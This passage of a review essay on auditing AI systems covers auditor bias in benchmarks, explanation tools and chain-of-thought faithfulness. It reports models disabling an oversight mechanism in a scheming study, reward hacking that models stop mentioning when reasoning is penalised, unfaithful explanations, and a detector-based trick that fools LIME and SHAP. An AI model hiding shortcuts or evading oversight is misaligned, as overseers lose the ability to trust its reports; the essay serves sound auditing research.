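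The simulation also made fairly good forecasts. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty predicted it in 7. Forecasts of the actual rate were generally within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

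The worst forecast was for what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, a form of cheating. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The error seems to have arisen mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use accurately enough. With a perfect copy of those conditions, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are particularly difficult to simulate because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. That makes the method hardest to apply to agents, which use tools constantly. A tool that responds oddly might also show the model that something is wrong.

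Random conversations contain few of the situations that worry safety researchers most. Hardly any user gives a chatbot the chance to switch off its own monitoring, so even a very large sample may never show what it would do. The study could expect to notice new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. It also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and companies that use the models through the programming interface. Researchers still have to invent scenarios to study rare opportunities, and models recognise those tests most easily.

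An outside auditor doesn't have OpenAI's conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The forecasts were weaker but still informative. An auditor could therefore use the method with black-box access alone. But developers can read public conversations too, and a model that has seen them in training might recognise them.

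## How the auditor's choices change the result

Even when a test is built from real conversations, someone has to decide which ones to include and what counts as misbehaviour. Every auditor has to choose what to ask, how to word it, how to score the answers and how to interpret the scores. These choices introduce auditor bias, which can reverse the conclusion even when the model stays the same and does not detect that it is being tested. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability and opinion, which researchers have repeated many times with small variations.

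### Five hundred questions with the same answer

In 2023 many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. One of its four tasks was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, from July, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune covered the study under a headline about a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem" (Confino, 2023).

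All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or 0% by always answering "no", without checking any of them. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave the same four model versions 500 composite numbers, which are not prime. They found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In one answer, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed the possible divisors of 19,997, then said that none of them worked without trying any. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" and that only their default guess had changed. They described this as a large change in behaviour, with no evidence of a change in capability.

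Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August and added composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 84% to 51%, a much smaller drop than before. This result doesn't quite fit the claim that all the versions were equally bad, because a model that always answers "prime" would score only about 50% on an even mix, well below 84%.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. But about 95% of the composite numbers in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have such a factor. On composites drawn at random, a model that recognises even numbers and multiples of five does fairly well. The March version may therefore have had some skill with easy composites, which the harder test left out.

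The programming task had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that an automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put quotation marks around its code, which made the judge reject it. After removing the extra text, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved from about 50% to 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor slightly overstated the problem in writing that the original test ignored whether the code was correct. The judge accepted only working solutions, so the score combined correctness and formatting. The quotation marks were a real fault, since the prompt had asked for code only and they could break software built on the model, but they weren't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

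A wider selection of tasks showed smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers on 21 benchmarks, and most of the changes it found were smaller than 5%, according to Chen and colleagues' revised paper. But a broad average can hide a serious change in one task, so neither a wide nor a narrow selection is right for every purpose.

### Making a model choose a side

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. In 10 of them,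 the researchers had instructed the model to pick one of the four answers.

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 without instructing them to choose an answer. Five of the ten gave at most one valid answer to the 62 statements, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers to about a quarter. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the model stressed in 95 that it couldn't express an opinion and gave arguments for both sides in 63. An auditor who forces a choice may therefore report an opinion that the model would not otherwise have expressed.

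The wording of the question also affects the result. Röttger and colleagues tried ten nearly identical versions on GPT-3.5 and on a model from the French company Mistral. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the test's two scales when they asked how it "perceives" a statement, and (−3.2, −4.4), much more left-wing and libertarian, when they asked it to "state" its opinion. For each model, the largest difference between two wordings was greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

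Finally, they asked the two models to write freely, for example in a blog post, but still take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and the Mistral model did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so the questionnaire may partly have measured a habit of agreeing, much as the prime-number test measured a habit of saying "yes". An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5 looked more centrist when the researchers negated the statements, which fits this explanation.

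*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses a political questionnaire, although *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* is often read as a reason to abandon them. It cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires, and acknowledges that fixed answers can't capture everything a model would say. A consistent lean is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' results, because their two models' positions changed but stayed within one quarter of the chart. But the direction of the lean can also depend on who is asking, as it did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

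### Unstable answers or crude scoring

A prompt's formatting can change a model's score even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only features that should not matter, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks, mostly with open models from 2023. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting.

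The format could also change which model looked better. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Significance tests account for luck in which questions the auditor used, but not for the choice of format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed the ranking.

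*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this instability comes from the scoring. Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by checking which of the permitted answers the model gives the highest probability, which is also how Sclar and colleagues obtained their main results. Hua and colleagues compared this method with having a second language model read the answer and judge whether it was correct. They tested Gemma 2, a small Google model, on school science questions with 12 different prompt templates. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when the second model judged the answers. The ranking of four open models also became far more stable with the second model as judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

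This is strong evidence that crude scoring had exaggerated the problem, but the paper's human check shows that some of it was real. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with all 12 templates. The result was the same under every template for 86% of the school science questions, but for only 52% of the questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. For the other 48%, the template determined whether Gemma 2 got the question right, even though the experiment removed the usual randomness in its answers. Many of those answers were probably guesses. Gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, so the choice of template matters less to an auditor who needs an average score than to one who needs to know how a model will respond to a particular dangerous request.

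Newer models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but they are still affected. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. That is small compared with the effects in older studies, but top models' scores are so close that a difference this small can still change their ranking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that results from ability tests are a reason to look for the same problem in safety tests, but do not show that it exists there.

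Scoring also requires a correct answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that solved those problems correctly would have been marked wrong.

### How strict the score should be

Suppose a task requires a ten-word answer and the auditor gives credit only if every word is right. If a model gets each word right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 11% of the time. At 90% per word it will pass 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. Steady progress on single words can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that this explains many of the jumps researchers reported as models grew larger. When they used scores that gave partial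 credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

They also accepted that some jumps might be real, according to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), and later studies have found jumps that remain when the score is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), models began to improve on two knowledge tests only after their general skill at predicting text had passed a certain level, even when researchers scored the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters of success and failure, even under a continuous score. An auditor who sees a jump should therefore check it with a second kind of score before deciding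 whether it is real.

A strict score can also reveal inconsistency that a lenient one hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues used the same answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

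Much of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right about 60% of the time. If each question had a 3% chance of being one the model always got wrong, that figure would be about 88%. The actual figure of 86% is close to this, so the best models' errors seem to come mainly from questions they repeatedly get wrong. Across all 18 models, consistent failures and occasional slips contributed about equally.

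The choice of score also affects how models compare. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Some of that gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Someone who can check each answer may care most about the single-try score, while a company that runs a process thousands of times unsupervised needs the strict one.

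Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their development panel had got it wrong, so neither number is an error rate for easy questions in general. The people they tested were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group, which is below the top models' single-try scores, and no person had to answer 16 times.

### What a racial gap in risk scores means

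Auditors can agree on the data and the scores and still disagree about what they show. COMPAS is a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label.

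ProPublica also claimed that other differences between the groups did not fully explain this gap. It reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score after it adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. Because the COMPAS formula was secret, ProPublica had to make an assumption about how it uses age. It sorted defendants into three broad age groups and treated everyone within a group as the same age.

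Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this assumption produced a misleading result. The lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests or other risk factors, fell by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. A 25-year-old and a 35-year-old with the same record would therefore get clearly different scores even if ProPublica had put them in the same age group. If the black defendants within a group are younger on average, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

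Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of each score. Adding race to a simple linear model reduced its typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, and more flexible methods gave similarly small gains. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That conclusion may be too strong. A variable can improve predictions very little and still reflect a noticeable difference between groups. If the model compared two groups of about equal size, that reduction would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 points, roughly the difference that four years of age makes to the score of a defendant in their twenties. The gap might come from questions about work, education and drug use, whose answers Rudin and colleagues did not have. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses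 about the formula.

Their criticism also does not refute ProPublica's first claim. They found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which may explain the unequal errors but does not remove them. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, had already accused the reporters in its *Response to ProPublica* of using misspecified models and misinterpreting the errors. ProPublica conceded a mistake in the records of four defendants that did not affect the results. It rejected the complaint that it had exaggerated the gap by combining "medium" and "high" scores. When it counted only "high" scores, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to get one as white defendants who did not reoffend.

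Much of this dispute is about what fairness requires. A score can be equally informative to a judge about both groups while wrongly labelling innocent members of one group more often. An auditor has to decide which of these matters, and cannot do so from data about COMPAS alone.

By contrast, better access could have settled the dispute about age. ProPublica had less than black-box access, since it saw the scores of real defendants but could not submit invented ones. An auditor who could enter the same questionnaire repeatedly, changing only the age, would soon have found how the score changes with age. The company's documentation would not have helped, because it gave a formula in which each year of age has the same effect. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin et al., 2020) points out that the company later called this description informal,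 which suggests that the real formula does transform age.

### Reading motives into answers

Language models make interpretation harder because they write like people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

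Those attempts also produced striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. They seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as a believer, but he recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers had prompted Nim without realising it. Terrace also considered a simpler explanation, that the animals had learned to keep signing until someone gave them food or a tickle.

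Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of AI models. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. When the model then learned that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, but the model may just have been following an emphatic instruction. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would have to repeat the test without the instruction and compare how often the model disabled the mechanism. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity), and a model that deceives when told to has demonstrated only the capability.

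A model that disables its oversight can do harm even if it does so only because it takes instructions too literally. The explanation matters more for predicting what the model will do in other situations. If the emphatic instruction caused the behaviour, the behaviour should become rare when nobody gives such instructions, whereas a model with a lasting goal of its own might pursue that goal anywhere.

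One transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, but not how common it is. The most dramatic transcript in a collection of thousands is likely to be unusual.

### What the remedies can fix

The most common advice is to vary the prompts and report the range of results. This is cheaper than many other remedies. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 prompt formats with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average. Results from *Humanity's First Exam* show why varying prompts is worthwhile even with current models. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three together. An auditor using only that variant would have thought the models far worse at such puzzles than they were, and an auditor who left it out would have missed a real weakness.

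*EvalSafetyGap* explains that running one prompt many times tests whether a result can be repeated, but not whether it holds under a different wording or order of answers. Varying the wording, however, can't correct a bad selection of questions. For example, an auditor could have asked in a hundred different ways whether 17,077 is prime and never noticed that every number in the test was prime.

Controls seem to be the most useful of these remedies because they test the auditor's interpretation as well as the measurement. A control is a comparison that should come out differently if the auditor's explanation is right. The prime test used composite numbers as its control, and Lamerton and Roger's tests for secret loyalty used substitute politicians. A political questionnaire can use negated statements. The weakness of controls is that the auditor must first think of the rival explanation.

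Auditors can also choose their prompts, scoring and definition of failure in advance. This stops them from trying ten wordings and reporting the most dramatic result. It can also filter out false alarms. In Liu and Yang's study of clinical models, most of the AI auditor's checkable reports failed a test the researchers had set beforehand. But a plan can contain the same mistake as an unplanned audit. If Chen and colleagues had registered their 500 primes in advance, perhaps no one would have objected.

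A rigid plan would be a poor way to search for hidden behaviour because auditors need to follow up odd answers. A sensible compromise is to explore freely first, then test any findings on new prompts with fixed scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers at least publish the exact prompt template, the model settings, the order of questions, the number of variants and how they combined the scores.

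Publication also lets other auditors find mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor could reanalyse the prime test within weeks because Chen and colleagues had released their data. Rudin and colleagues write that they found the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because its data and code were public. In both cases the critics had different assumptions from the original auditors, which probably mattered more than the fact that someone had checked.

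Having several auditors helps much less if they all work in the same way. Of the 12 studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, 10 forced the model to choose an answer, and only three checked the robustness of their results in any way other than repeating the same prompts. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5. Agreement among such similar studies is much weaker evidence than agreement among studies with different methods. The same applies to AI auditors that all start from one standard set of scenarios. In AuditBench, starting from such a set steered the investigations towards the wrong faults. Leaving aside conflicts of interest, adding an auditor who doubts the first one's method is therefore more valuable than adding several who share it.

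### Choices that remain with full access

White-box access would settle some of these disputes. The COMPAS formula would show how the score uses age, and a model's activations might show whether it had really tried any divisors. But the auditor would still have to decide which numbers to test, how strict the score should be and whether equal error rates are the right standard of fairness.

More access can make a measurement worse. The probability scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise needs grey-box access, while reading the model's written answer needs only black-box access and gave far steadier results. The probabilities were accurate, but the auditor had used them to answer a slightly different question, namely which of the listed labels the model was most likely to write.

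A probe can mislead in the same way as a forced-choice questionnaire, which gives every model a political position. A probe trained to separate Republican from Democratic tweets will place any text, even a recipe, somewhere between the two. Readers may also interpret a probe's score according to its name, which is risky when the probe raises false alarms, as the "deception" probes did in the sandbagging game.

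An auditor may also be looking for a stable opinion that the model doesn't have. Röttger and colleagues suggest that their models had a stable default opinion on some issues, while on others each prompt was more like a random draw from a range of opinions. In the second case, even access to every weight would not reveal a single true view. They recommend claims about how a model behaves in particular settings, such as writing opinion pieces for users, instead of claims about what it believes in general.

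## Whether a system's explanations reveal why it acted

People affected by an automated decision often want to know the reason for it, and in some places, including the European Union, they may have a legal right to one, according to Casper and colleagues. An auditor with only query access can look for the reason by changing the inputs and watching the output, or by asking the system for an explanation. Either approach can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong.

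### Estimating the influence of each input

LIME and SHAP are popular tools that explain a single decision by changing its inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant an approval score of 10%. LIME makes many copies of the application with changes such as a higher income or a smaller loan, and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores. If an extra €1,000 of income raises the sum by two points and a longer loan hardly changes it, LIME lists income as an important reason for the low score and loan length as an unimportant one.

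LIME gives each copy x′ a weight w(x′), which is larger for copies closer to the real application. If f is the lender's model and g is the simple formula, LIME picks the g that minimises the sum of w(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² over all copies, plus a penalty for each feature that g uses (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

SHAP replaces some of the applicant's details with typical values from other applicants and compares the different combinations. Suppose that only income and age matter, and the model gives these scores:

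| What the model receives | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Typical income, typical age | 60% |
| Applicant's income, typical age | 40% |
| Typical income, applicant's age | 50% |
| Applicant's income, applicant's age | 10% |

The applicant's income lowers the score by 20 points if the age is typical and by 40 if the age is the applicant's own. SHAP averages the two and assigns 30 points to income. It assigns 20 points to age by the same method. The two add up to the full 50-point difference between 60% and 10%. An auditor would conclude that the model penalises the applicant's age.

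Both tools need only queries, but many of those queries describe people who could not exist. A tool that changes each detail separately may generate a profile of a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. Because the model was trained on real applicants, its scores for such profiles may be almost arbitrary, yet they still shape the explanation, even if the lender is honest.

A dishonest lender can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on altered records. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from these altered ones. They then used a biased model to decide the cases the detector classified as real, and a harmless model to decide the rest.

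One test used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, a biased model that decided purely by gender, and a harmless model that used only loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked those payments as the most important feature for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. In tests on the COMPAS data and a dataset about crime in US communities, the biased models used only race. LIME misidentified the most important feature in every case, while SHAP did so in 84% of cases on COMPAS and 100% on the crime data. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, SHAP's error rate fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data, because SHAP divides importance among several features when no single one explains the score.

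Fooling SHAP also kept the lender from applying its biased model to every real person. The detector sometimes misclassified real people's records as altered, so the combined model agreed with the biased one on only 75–91% of real cases, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME. Models built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, so an auditor who doesn't announce the method in advance has an advantage.

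A simpler test, changing only the gender on a real application, would probably have exposed the lender. The altered application would still look real, so the detector would most likely pass it to the biased model, and the decision would flip. Slack and colleagues didn't try this. This kind of paired comparison, which also revealed political flattery, is known to miss discrimination that works through a proxy. If the lender uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, changing only the applicant's race will not change the decision. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars and computer scientists who argue that such correlations make discrimination hard to detect even in a fully transparent model.

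### A reason that fits one decision

The lender itself often supplies the explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their shoes.

A lender can hide its use of an applicant's age even if every explanation must refer to true facts about the applicant and fit the decision. It first decides with a model that uses age. Then it builds another model that ignores age but gives this applicant the same decision, and explains that one. Such models are easy to find, since exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore age will agree with any single decision. An applicant who sees one decision and one explanation therefore can't tell whether the lender is honest.

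An auditor may be able to check a lender's explanation of a decision by comparing two loan applications. If they differ only in age and get different decisions, the lender uses age, whatever reasons it gave. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that every discriminating model has at least one such pair, though an auditor might have to try every possible input to find it.

To see how hard this is in practice, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data. They took four sensitive details from one applicant (employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) and gave them to another. Swapping all four changed the decision 4.25% of the time, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They calculate that an auditor needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for a 99% chance of finding at least one revealing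 pair, but those figures correspond to a 99.9% chance. About 110 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that such lies are hard to detect, which is true for a rejected customer with a single application. A lender could also block anyone who sends too many. But 1,700 pairs is a modest number for an auditor with access to a programming interface. Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and a lender that relied more heavily on age would produce revealing pairs more often. The auditor's proof comes entirely from the decisions, and the lender's explanations serve only as the claims it contradicts.

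### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can explain themselves in words. When a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, researchers call that reasoning a chain of thought. They call it faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, for example by always putting the right answer in the same position in the worked examples. The models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. The study predated models trained specifically to reason at length, so it left open whether the newer models' explanations would mention such cues more often.

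In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, hidden data containing the answer, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer improperly. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and the open Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which summarises these results, adds that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an explanation that is long and looks careful is not necessarily complete.

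Young ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints about the user's opinion less often (53.9%) than most other kinds, which makes flattery harder for an auditor to detect from the reasoning.

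These percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for scoring alone to explain.

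A model may also mention some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, an average over all hints is a poor guide to whether a model would mention the influences that most worry an auditor.

Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is larger than Y and again when asked whether Y is larger than X, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not fully faithful.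 An auditor can run this test with queries alone.

### Training a model not to mention its shortcuts

Models sometimes learn to earn a high score in training by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. Young reports that when the Anthropic researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

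Google found a related effect by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lower the penalty by not writing about them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features that suggested a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

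An auditor who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming much rarer when they were probably becoming more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Google also found that mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which makes the penalty the likely cause of the decline. However, both figures come from a small run that was not part of any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

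*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes mistakes at Anthropic similar to Google's. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning could make observers wrongly believe that a model's bad behavior was unintentional. Later models could also learn to reason misleadingly if developers start training them on the affected model's reasoning. An outside auditor can't find out about such incidents by querying the finished model and has to rely on the developer to disclose them.

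### When written reasoning is good evidence

In the hint experiments, the model hardly needs to reason. Once it has seen a hint, it can choose the suggested option without writing anything about the hint. But in a task with many dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later.

Evidence from hard tasks is more encouraging. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult science problem while making its reasoning appear to be about another subject. A second model read the reasoning, and neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could fool it without becoming significantly less accurate on the problem.

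A model's written reasoning can also be very useful for catching misconduct, even when it is incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than watching only its actions and outputs, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty. The same asymmetry applies to written signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

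Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning, and an auditor should give the reasoning little weight as an explanation.

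Fewer tasks now require models to write out their reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do much more than its predecessor without writing anything down, and it has better control over what it does write. The article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Developers may also overlook the problem. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for it existed yet.

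Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Casper and colleagues favour gradient-based methods, which stay close to the actual input and so avoid most of the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. For image classifiers, these methods can produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. But Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues, who changed these maps at will by altering images in ways that people could not see. An auditor can at least read written reasoning directly, without a tool that may introduce its own errors.

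### What an outside auditor gets to see

Many outside auditors never see a model's full reasoning. The programming interface described in Google's *Gemini thinking* returns only the final output by default, though developers can request a summary of the reasoning. A summary may well leave out a passing remark about a hint or a shortcut, even though that remark could be the evidence the auditor needs.

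Young's results suggest how much an auditor loses by seeing only a model's final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A more innocent explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. The search may also have counted passages that mention the hint without admitting that it changed the answer. Under either explanation, most of the evidence available to an auditor is in text that the developer may withhold.

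Developers could at least tell outsiders how far to trust a model's reasoning. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers in July 2025 to measure how well others can monitor this reasoning and to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards.

An auditor who sees only the final answer can still treat the stated reason as a prediction and test it. If a lender's assistant attributes a rejection to low income, the auditor can raise the income and change nothing else. If the application still fails at every plausible income, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it succeeds, income matters, but the assistant may still have left out another factor, such as the applicant's age.

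## Deployed systems: parts that outside tests cannot separate

If an auditor raises an applicant's income and the lending decision changes, the auditor learns how the whole product responds, but not which part caused the change. The model's output may have changed, or the lender may have added an instruction or a separate rule that overrides the model. A chat assistant can have many such parts, and an outsider often can't tell which of them affected an answer.

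| Part | What it does | What an auditor might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Add the company's text to each conversation, sometimes with notes from the user's earlier chats | The model is politically neutral by nature |
| Filters | Block or replace dangerous requests and answers | The model refuses dangerous requests |
| Router | Sends each request to one of several models | One model is strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others |
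| Search and other tools | Fetch information or run code | The model knows a recent fact |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance affects the choice of words | The model is consistent whatever the settings |
| Model version | Determines which trained network is behind the product's name | Two audits a few months apart tested the same model |

### The same 1% from two very different models

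Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share h of the auditor's questions, and a filter blocks a share b of those answers. The auditor then sees harmful answers at a rate of h × (1 − b). If that rate is 1%, the model may be fairly safe, with h = 1% and no filter. Alternatively, h may be 50%, with a filter that blocks 98% of the harmful answers, since 50% × 2% is also 1%.

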